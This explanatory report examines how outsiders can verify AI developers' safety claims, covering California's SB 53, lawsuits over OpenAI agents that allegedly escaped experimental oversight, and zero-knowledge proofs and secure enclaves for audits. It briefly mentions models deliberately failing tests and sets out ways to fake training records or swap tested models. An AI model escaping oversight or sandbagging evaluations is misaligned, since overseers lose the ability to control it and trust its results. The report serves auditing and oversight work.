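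On the Midas Project's reading, the High classification settles the question, and anyone can check that classification because OpenAI published it. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on that risk. On OpenAI's reading, the model's autonomy is a decisive input, and outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement of it.

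They cannot repeat even a comparison like 12 against 20, because OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests, and a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that the model completed 80 per cent of its simulated network attacks, up from about 53 per cent for its predecessor, and took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently.

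OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. OpenAI's framework may not require equal caution in both cases, but a developer that had treated autonomy the way OpenAI treated cybersecurity might well have concluded that it needed the safeguards.

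The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute is still some evidence in the law's favour. The Midas Project built its complaint from public documents, and because the framework was now legally binding, OpenAI had to defend its interpretation as a matter of law. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Under the law, a company can choose and change its own plan, but it may not break the plan or lie about it.

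### Who can demand the missing evidence

California's later investigation of OpenAI shows how hard it can be to get private records even with legal powers. The state opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena at the end of September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November it sued. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". The state also accused OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

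These are allegations, and a company may have lawful reasons to contest a subpoena. But if the allegations are accurate, the state's lawyers had the same trouble as an ordinary reader in telling whether the company's disclosures were complete.

The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. A developer can therefore be sued over its safety claims under laws other than SB 53. Four non-profit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).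 If that case reaches discovery, the groups may be able to demand internal documents, which SB 53 gives them no right to see.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed gave the state's attorney general and homeland security division access to a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in early 2026 brought the law much closer to California's SB 53 and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general will also be able to sue them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, as following the same model as SB 53 and RAISE, including the redactions.

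The European Union gives its regulator more information by default. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and their reports on each model, and may publish shorter versions. Officials can therefore compare the public version with the full one without first suspecting a violation, although the developer wrote both. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding further information and evaluating models itself.

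### How much liability adds to a hidden figure

Liability can make a private figure more believable because signing a false statement is riskier than signing a true one. A developer whose model scored 12 risks little by publishing that figure, but one that publishes 12 when it knows the true count was 22 creates written evidence against itself, and any engineer who worked on the test could later contradict it. The second developer will be less willing to sign if it expects a high enough chance of being caught and a large enough penalty.

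The law may also reduce honest mistakes. A manager who wants to show that a statement was reasonable has a reason to ask how the staff obtained a number before publishing it. METR's questions prompted Anthropic to check its training records this way in 2025, and fear of a lawsuit could prompt the same check at a company with no outside evaluator.

But liability does little about mistakes that survive a reasonable check. The good-faith exception would probably have protected a manager who mistakenly certified that Anthropic's biological filters covered all traffic. The exception is still sensible, because penalties for every honest error would give developers a strong reason to say less and to avoid looking for mistakes they would then have to admit.

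Vague rules weaken liability further, because a developer can often defend its statement as a reasonable interpretation of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Quantitative thresholds would help, but some would be hard to set well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warns that even cyber capability and loss of control lack agreed evaluation methods. Under that framework, a federal agency would develop the methods later with the companies it would be evaluating.

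The chance of getting caught also seems low when the evidence stays inside the company. SB 53 creates no inspectors, and the state's best source may be an employee willing to risk their career. The penalty may also be small relative to the company's revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, about the smallest that the law counts as large, and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. Several violations could multiply the total, and a public finding that a company lied about safety might cost it far more in lost customers. Still, the penalty itself would do little to deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release.

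Liability therefore adds the most credibility to precise statements about things that several employees know, such as "We ran this test once." It adds much less to a statement that internal experts found no long-range autonomy, because it would be hard to prove that the experts had not believed it.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow, but the legislature dropped it.

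On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire auditors much sooner, in an accord they signed with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice-president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

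The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026).

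The deadlines do not determine what the auditors may see, or whether a company may block or edit their findings. An auditor who receives only finished reports could check the arithmetic but could not look for runs left out of the reports. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum control standards are ready, so the first contracts may be vague on some of these terms.

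Although the accord with the White House is voluntary, it may have some legal force in California. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, and bans them from misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that showed its auditor very little and then advertised a thorough independent audit could face a penalty under that law.

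## Zero-knowledge proofs of test results and training runs

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord may never see a developer's weights or training data. A zero-knowledge proof could still give them stronger evidence than a signed statement, because it lets a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly on files it keeps secret. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and researchers have more recently adapted them to AI. A developer can now prove which answers a model gave to a set of questions and, for small models, how training produced the weights. Such a proof is practically impossible to fake if the mathematics and software are sound, so most of the remaining doubt is about the secret files.

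### How commitments and proofs work

A developer usually makes a commitment with a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer who has published a file's hash therefore has no known practical way to substitute a different file later.

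A hash alone may not keep a small file secret. If the file contained only a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

To prove a computation, the developer first writes every intermediate value into a large grid. Fixed equations link these values, and the equations all hold only if every step is right. For example, running a model often involves picking the larger of two numbers, a and b. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, check the claimed answer c by requiring that (c − a)(c − b) = 0, so c must equal one of the two numbers. They also require that neither c − a nor c − b is negative, so c must be the larger.

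The grid for a large model is too big for an outsider to check value by value, and doing so would reveal the weights. Many proof systems therefore encode the grid as polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1). Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the developer got one step wrong, an equation that should hold everywhere will fail almost everywhere. Checking it at a single random point will nearly always expose the error. With a degree of one million and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible points, the chance of missing the error is about 5 in 100 trillion.

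The developer must not know the point before committing to the polynomials, so the software calculates the point from a hash of the commitment. Random padding hides the real values. The result is a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that anyone can check without contacting the developer again.

These equations work with whole numbers, but AI chips work with rounded fractions, so in most systems the developer has to convert the model before proving anything about it. The converted model's answers may differ slightly from the original's.

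### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of proofs of test scores that could work with almost any kind of model. Applying its method to the earlier test of 100 dangerous tasks would take six steps.

1. The developer converts the model into equations and publishes the hash of its weights. It also creates a proving key for making proofs and a verification key for checking them.
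2. The developer or an evaluator fixes the test set of 100 tasks.
3. The developer runs the model on the tasks in the ordinary way and saves the answers.
4. The developer makes a proof for each answer, with the task as a public input and the weights as a secret one. Each proof includes the hash of the weights.
5. The developer adds up the score and publishes it with the proofs.
6. Anyone with the verification key checks the proofs, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and checks the total.

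In the simplest version, the developer publishes all the answers. Outsiders can then use them to investigate other questions, such as whether a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy performs much worse on some groups of people. The developer can instead combine the proofs into one that reveals only the score. This keeps the answers private, but outsiders can no longer study them, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the score.

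For dangerous tasks, publishing the answers could mean publishing 12 sets of working instructions, but hiding them means that the grading also needs a proof. Grading is easy to prove on a multiple-choice test, where the code only compares letters. It is much harder to prove if the grader has to run an attack program and check whether it works. South and colleagues note that tests with complicated scoring would need their own version of the combined proof.

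Proofs also leave a gap in tests where the model uses tools. The model might run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. A proof can show that the committed weights gave a certain reply to that result, but not that the result was genuine, because it came from a computer that the developer controls. If the developer had quietly disabled a hacking tool, every reply would still pass the check, but the score would understate the model's hacking ability.

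### What the score's proof leaves open

The developer has proved that it has weights matching the published hash and that those weights give the stated answers to the public questions. This is strong evidence that the developer ran the part of the test the proof covers. A developer could no longer invent the answers, or run the test on one model and attribute the score to another with a different hash.

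Customers still don't know whether they are using the tested model. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the published hash. The developer can answer customers immediately and generate the proof later, which the researchers call "predict, then prove". Since the customer already has the reply, the developer can't switch to the right model after hearing the challenge.

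Each challenge covers only one reply, but challenging replies at random can provide evidence about the rest. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its replies, 59 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That calculation fails if the provider can guess who is likely to issue a challenge and always gives those customers the right model.

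The proof also can't show whether the developer ran other tests. The developer could test 27 versions of a model, make a proof for each and publish only the one for the version with the most reassuring score. An evaluator could limit this by requiring the developer to commit to one set of weights before the evaluator chooses the questions. This would also stop the developer from training the model to fail those questions, which is a risk because the method makes them public.

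A zero-knowledge proof also does not show that the test was adequate. If the 100 tasks are too easy, or the model deliberately fails them, a developer can give a valid proof of a misleading score.

### Proving a training run

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied the same idea to training. Their system, ZkAudit, lets a developer prove that a hidden dataset produced a hidden model, and then answer questions about either one.

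The developer first commits to every record in the dataset and posts the commitments in a fixed order. A public source of random numbers then sets the order in which the records are used for training, so the developer can't choose an order that steers the result. The developer trains the model in small batches and proves for each one that it ran the model, measured the error and adjusted the weights as the published training method requires. At the end it publishes a commitment to the final weights, and anyone can check the chain of proofs from the starting weights to the final ones.

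An outsider can then send the developer a program, such as one that searches the dataset for a copyrighted book. The developer runs the program on the committed files and publishes the result with a proof that it ran the program correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also discuss checking whether a social network's recommendation system suppresses certain posts.

Other ways of keeping the files secret have serious drawbacks. The developer could let a trusted third party inspect them, but both sides would have to agree on someone with the right expertise and strong security. Alternatively, several parties could compute the answer jointly without showing each other their data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even a small image model this way, with protection against dishonest participants, could require sending up to 5 petabytes of data and cost about $450,000. They estimate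 that a ZkAudit audit could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier.

However, these models were small, and proving was slow. Proving one training step on a single image took about 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which many developers keep secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge a second limitation that matters more for safety claims. The system does not protect against *data poisoning*, in which someone manipulates the training data, because a developer can commit to bad data as easily as good data.

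### A false dataset that passes every check

Suppose a model consists of a single number, its weight, which starts at 0. Training moves the weight halfway towards the average of the records. The developer has four records: 2, 4, 6 and 20. The 20 stands for a file of hazardous biology research that the developer promised not to use. It breaks the promise and trains on all four, so the average is 8 and the final weight is 4.

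| Records | Average | Final weight | Includes 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 20 (used to train the model on sale) | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 6 (trimmed dataset) | 4 | 2 | No |
| 6, 8, 10 (false dataset) | 8 | 4 | No |

The developer could commit to the trimmed dataset and train a second model on it, which would have a weight of 2. It could then prove that the committed records produce this weight and do not include 20. Both proofs would be valid, but the developer would still be selling the model with a weight of 4. An outsider would discover the deception only by demanding proof that customers' answers come from the model with a weight of 2.

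The false dataset also passes that check. Its records also average 8, so the developer can prove that the records produce a weight of 4, that they do not include 20, and that customers are using a model with this weight. Every proof is valid, even though the developer trained the model on the hazardous file.

Developers can falsify real datasets more easily by mislabelling them. Suppose an auditor asks whether every document in the training data was licensed, and the program checks for a tag that reads "licensed". The developer could add the tag to every document before making the commitment. The answer would be yes, with a valid proof, even if the developer had copied half the documents without permission.

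### Different data, same weights

In real neural networks, different datasets can also lead to almost the same weights. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying whether a company that is asked to remove someone's data from a trained model can prove that it did.

Each batch of training data moves a model's weights by a certain amount in a certain direction. Thudi and colleagues took the batches that contained an unwanted record and searched the rest of the data for batches that would move the weights in almost the same way. By substituting these, they could construct a plausible training history in which the record never appeared but the model ended up almost the same. They called this *forging*. An outsider with only the final weights therefore can't determine whether the developer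 used a particular record, and has to examine the training process.

The forged weights were very close to the originals but not identical. Different chips round numbers differently, so a verifier who repeats a training run may have to accept small discrepancies, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. ZkAudit leaves much less room for this because its whole-number calculations must match exactly. The developer must also commit to the data before learning the random order, so it can't pick convenient batches one at a time. These rules make the known method of forging much harder, but they don't stop a developer from training a clean model for the audit and selling another.

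Forging a training record hides more about what the developer did than about what the model can do, because if two datasets produce identical weights, the resulting models will behave identically on any fair test. The training history still matters when a safety claim relies on it, for example when a developer argues that a model can't help with biological weapons because it never saw the relevant research.

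### A witness on the developer's network

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to check much larger training runs (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the researchers point out that regulators depend on developers to report the number. Under their proposal, a developer could commit before training to a limit on its total computation and prove that the running total never exceeded it.

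Before the run starts, the developer commits to its training method, its starting weights and its dataset. It builds a *Merkle tree* from the dataset by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The developer can later prove that a record belongs to the tree by revealing one hash from each level, about 30 for a dataset of a billion records.

During training, the developer keeps publishing hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, each linked to the one before. An auditor then picks some records at random, and the developer must prove that it carried out one full training step on them, which connects the written method to real computing equipment.

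The auditor later chooses steps to challenge. For each one, the developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step and proves that a random sample of the values is correct and matches the earlier hashes. If at least 1 per cent of the values in a calculation were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. Developers would therefore find it very hard to falsify a whole step that an auditor later challenged.

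Falsifying a few steps might be easier. If a developer falsified 100 steps out of a million and the auditor challenged 1,000 at random, the auditor would have only about a 10 per cent chance of picking a falsified one. Those 100 steps could involve a lot of text, since each step in a large run can process millions of words.

The developer makes all the commitments described so far, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognised that it could fabricate a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. They therefore added a *network tap*, a device that the auditor owns and attaches to the cables between the developer's machines. Machines that train a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results. The tap hashes these messages as they pass, and the developer's answers to later challenges must match the recorded hashes.

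The tap is an outside anchor that would also make forgery harder, because a developer who substituted a false dataset would have to match the messages sent throughout the run as well as the final weights. But the tap can't record messages that stay inside one machine, and it provides no information about data centres without one. It also can't detect whether documents were mislabelled before training began. An auditor could use a public filter to estimate how much of the committed data is hazardous, but the estimate would be only as good as the filter.

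Some developers may not want an auditor's equipment on their network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer's own network cards record the traffic and sign the results instead. This would be easier to install, but an attacker could compromise the cards' software or tamper with the cards before delivery.

### The proposal's estimates and omissions

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. For a $100 million run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, that would be $2 million to $10 million. The largest part comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. Chips often add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding, and forcing a fixed order slows them down. The estimate for this part, 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, comes from a model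 with only 7 billion parameters on eight chips.

They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. Nobody has built the full system, so the cost and schedule are both estimates that depend on progress on 13 open problems, such as matching each network message to its part of the calculation.

The most serious problem is proving *backpropagation*, the calculation of how to adjust the weights after each batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million or more parameters, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to rethink the protocol. This seems to conflict with their own survey of earlier work, which includes VeriLoRA, a system that proved individual *fine-tuning* steps, which adjust an existing model, for models of up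 to 13 billion parameters. The claim may refer to full training with the rounded fractions that AI chips use, which the proposal would check directly and earlier systems did not.

The proposal also omits much of how companies now build their best models. It covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage, and only for models that use all their weights for every word. Many leading models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights at a time. Developers also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. A model could acquire dangerous abilities during that stage, and even a perfect proof of its pre-training would not reveal them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave out training spread across several data centres, and they regard all of these omissions as possible extensions.

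### Cost and scale in late 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers are much further along than proofs of its training. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a language model, but that figure came from 2024 work and is now out of date.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced a reply. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights Meta has made public. The one previous proof of Maverick's output took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered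 you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, more than 5,000 times as fast, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

The table compares FlashProve with three earlier systems, using figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collected.

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model (parameters) | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
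| ZKML (2024) | A model's output | 81 million | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through a model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | A model's output | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 |

FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the proving work grows with the number of parameters used. FlashProve also proves many requests together after the model has answered them, and loads the weights a little at a time so that they fit on one chip.

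*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that this commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment and, for each request, a proof of about 19 megabytes. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, or 21 seconds on a single thread.

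Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. A company could hardly afford to do this for every customer, but proving only randomly chosen replies would take much less chip time. If a proof takes 80 times as long as a reply, proving one reply in every 1,000 adds about 8 per cent to the total chip time. A service that gives a million replies a day would then make 1,000 proofs a day. If someone else chose those replies at random after the provider had sent them, a provider that used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its replies would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected that day.

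Proving a test result might take even less computation, because a test involves far fewer replies. At nine seconds each, 100 short requests would take about 15 minutes on one chip. But accounts differ on how much of a reply each proof covers. Constantin describes one proof for each request of 1,024 tokens, whereas Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that each proof verified a single new token, calculated from the 1,024 tokens before it. If Radar Digital is right, 15 minutes would be enough to prove 100 single-token multiple-choice answers but not 100 computer programs.

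FlashProve can't yet handle the tests that matter most, because a request can contain no more than 1,024 tokens and a model attempting a serious cyberattack would soon exceed that. Radar Digital adds that the prototype uses a whole-number version of the model and works only when the model always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services often add randomness to this choice. A developer could probably test a model without the randomness, but would then have to show that the score also applied to the service customers use.

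The software may contain mistakes. Claude helped write it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic's researchers proved the software's main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one meant for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

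Even a perfect version would prove less about safety than customers might assume, because the commitment covers the weights, while the filters that block dangerous requests are usually separate programs. During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological filters were missing from its human-feedback platforms, contractors could have received valid proofs that the right model was answering them. A provider would also have to commit to the filters and prove that they ran.

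Knowing which weights are running is still useful. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proof of a model's version as technically feasible and commercially valuable, because an auditor could use it to check whether an earlier evaluation still applies. Developers would benefit too, because they could use the same proofs to detect tampering by an employee or intruder.

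Other groups report similar speeds, though outsiders can't confirm all of them. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. It used one sequence of about 16,000 tokens, far longer than FlashProve allows. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* observes that as of 12 August nobody outside the company could rerun the tests, and reviewers couldn't assess the method's security because Attestable had not said which proof system it used. Anthropic released FlashProve's code, so other researchers can repeat its measurements on the same public model. For an auditor who needs evidence today, noze points to remote attestation, which requires less computation but relies on the security of the chip.

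## Tests and safeguards run inside secure enclaves

Remote attestation from a secure enclave lets an auditor check how a developer ran a test without a mathematical proof of every calculation. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation for an enclave on a modern AI chip at less than 5 per cent. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and, to some extent, whoever runs the machine.

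### How the chip's report supports a claim

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip that can host an enclave. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign reports. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it.

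An evaluator could run the 100 dangerous tasks inside an enclave. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware comes first, then the operating system, then the program that gives the model its tasks and counts the successes. These hashes are called *measurements*, and the chip signs the whole set. Replacing the counting program with another would change its measurement.

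A measurement is a string of characters, so the evaluator still has to find out which program it belongs to. The evaluator can do this if the developer uses *reproducible builds*, meaning that the source code is public and always produces the same finished file. The evaluator, or someone it trusts, can then rebuild the program, hash it and compare the two strings. If they differ, even one honest person who runs this check can expose a substitution. Trask and colleagues point out that without reproducible builds, an outsider can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which one.

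*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that the evaluator makes before sending any tasks. The evaluator confirms that the report's signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurements match the expected ones, and that the report contains a random number the evaluator has just chosen, which means it can't be an old report that somebody saved. If all three checks succeed, the evaluator encrypts the tasks with a public key from the report so that only this enclave can read them.

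The evaluator then has good evidence of which program is running, but the program may be flawed. If it allows remote log-ins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report. The lowest layers of software are also secret, so the evaluator must trust Intel or AMD about them. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the signature already depends on the same company's keys.

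Bicakci's paper is about a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. Attestation could show that the right model read an unaltered application under the right scoring rules, but not that it gave a good score. The proposed record includes a hash of the application as submitted and another of the cleaned-up text that the model read. An applicant who kept the original file could hash it to see whether the agency started from a different version. But the agency cleans the text outside the enclave, so someone would still have to check that it removed nothing important.

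### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In a safety test, the evaluator has the tasks but usually not a copy of the model. On 27 August 2026, Google announced that outsiders had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without showing Google their questions or receiving the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training.

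AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, ran one test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test created by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own secret prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

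Both evaluators used PySyft, an open-source program that lets organisations run joint computations on files they keep from each other. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
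3. Both request a signed report from the enclave and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files, and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever parties agreed to receive them.

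The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor, both of which had enclave features (Intel's is called TDX). Google sent the model's weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the two evaluators, AVERI and the Singapore institute, did not see the weights. The evaluators learned how the model answered their prompts, but the public learned only that the method worked, because the technical paper gives no scores. Even a good score would have been modest evidence of safety. MLCommons warns that a model can do well on AILuminate without being safe, and that results vary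 considerably with the choice of prompts.

Besides preventing leaks, the procedure makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. Since the enclave runs code only after both sides approve it, AVERI would know how many times anyone had used its prompts there. But a developer could still write similar prompts, test many versions of its model on them and submit the most cautious version.

An earlier trial had shown that two organisations could work together in this way, but it protected nothing valuable. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology questions in 2024. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent transferring files, running the computation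 and returning the results. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the Gemini test.

### The trust that remained

AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the Gemini model. PySyft's design normally lets redacted code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Google's code relied on private versions of some functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken more engineering than the project could manage. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement.

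The approved list exists to protect the prompts, but unread code also weakens the evidence about the answers, because it could, in principle, send the questions to a different model or add a filter that customers don't get. AVERI could confirm from a measurement that the code had stayed the same throughout the test, but not what the code did.

Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys as an input. However, the source code and expected measurements are public, and outsiders have validated the build process.

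The parties also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google, which also owned the model and the data centre. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked it. Neither company had built the model or written the questions.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator fears. If AVERI mainly feared that its prompts would accidentally end up in Google's training data, the enclave was a strong safeguard, because Google's staff would have had to bypass it deliberately. An outsider who suspected Google of cheating would be much less reassured. Still, Google sells the same kind of enclave to its cloud customers and would risk a valuable business by tampering with one.

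### Whether customers use the tested model

The published procedure has no step that confirms the tested weights are the ones customers use. AVERI could check the enclave's software, but Google supplied the weights. Nothing suggests that Google supplied a specially cautious version, but an outsider could not rule this out from the attestation report.

An ordinary test through the developer's online service has the opposite strengths. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) names the exact model version and reports that Google obtained its scores through the Gemini API, the connection that software developers use. Outsiders can send questions to the same version, which ties the test much more closely to the model customers use. But an outside evaluator would reveal its prompts to Google by doing so. The same document shows that a newer Flash-Lite model existed by March 2026,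 five months before Google announced the double-blind test, so the double-blind result may also have covered a model that some customers were already replacing.

AVERI could get some evidence of whether the enclave and the online service run the same model by sending both a few hundred public questions and comparing the answers. If the enclave's model refused far more often, the two models would probably be different. The questions would have to include hazardous ones, because a version trained to be cautious only about weapons would answer cooking questions normally. A filter on the online service could change the answers even if the weights were identical.

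### Carrying an audit result to the customer

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct solution, in which the customer's service runs in an enclave too. Their design has three steps.

1. *Preparation* is optional. Some enclaves are too small for a large model, so a program inside the enclave compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. The chip signs a report that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
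2. In the *audit*, the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, along with a signed report that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. During *use*, the developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares its hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. A customer gets a signed report with each reply, linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

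If the developer's model had scored 12 in such an audit, a customer could confirm that the same model was answering today. The check would also catch an honest mistake, such as an engineer installing the wrong version. The customer could keep the signed report and use it to show a regulator that a dangerous reply came from a model that had passed its audit.

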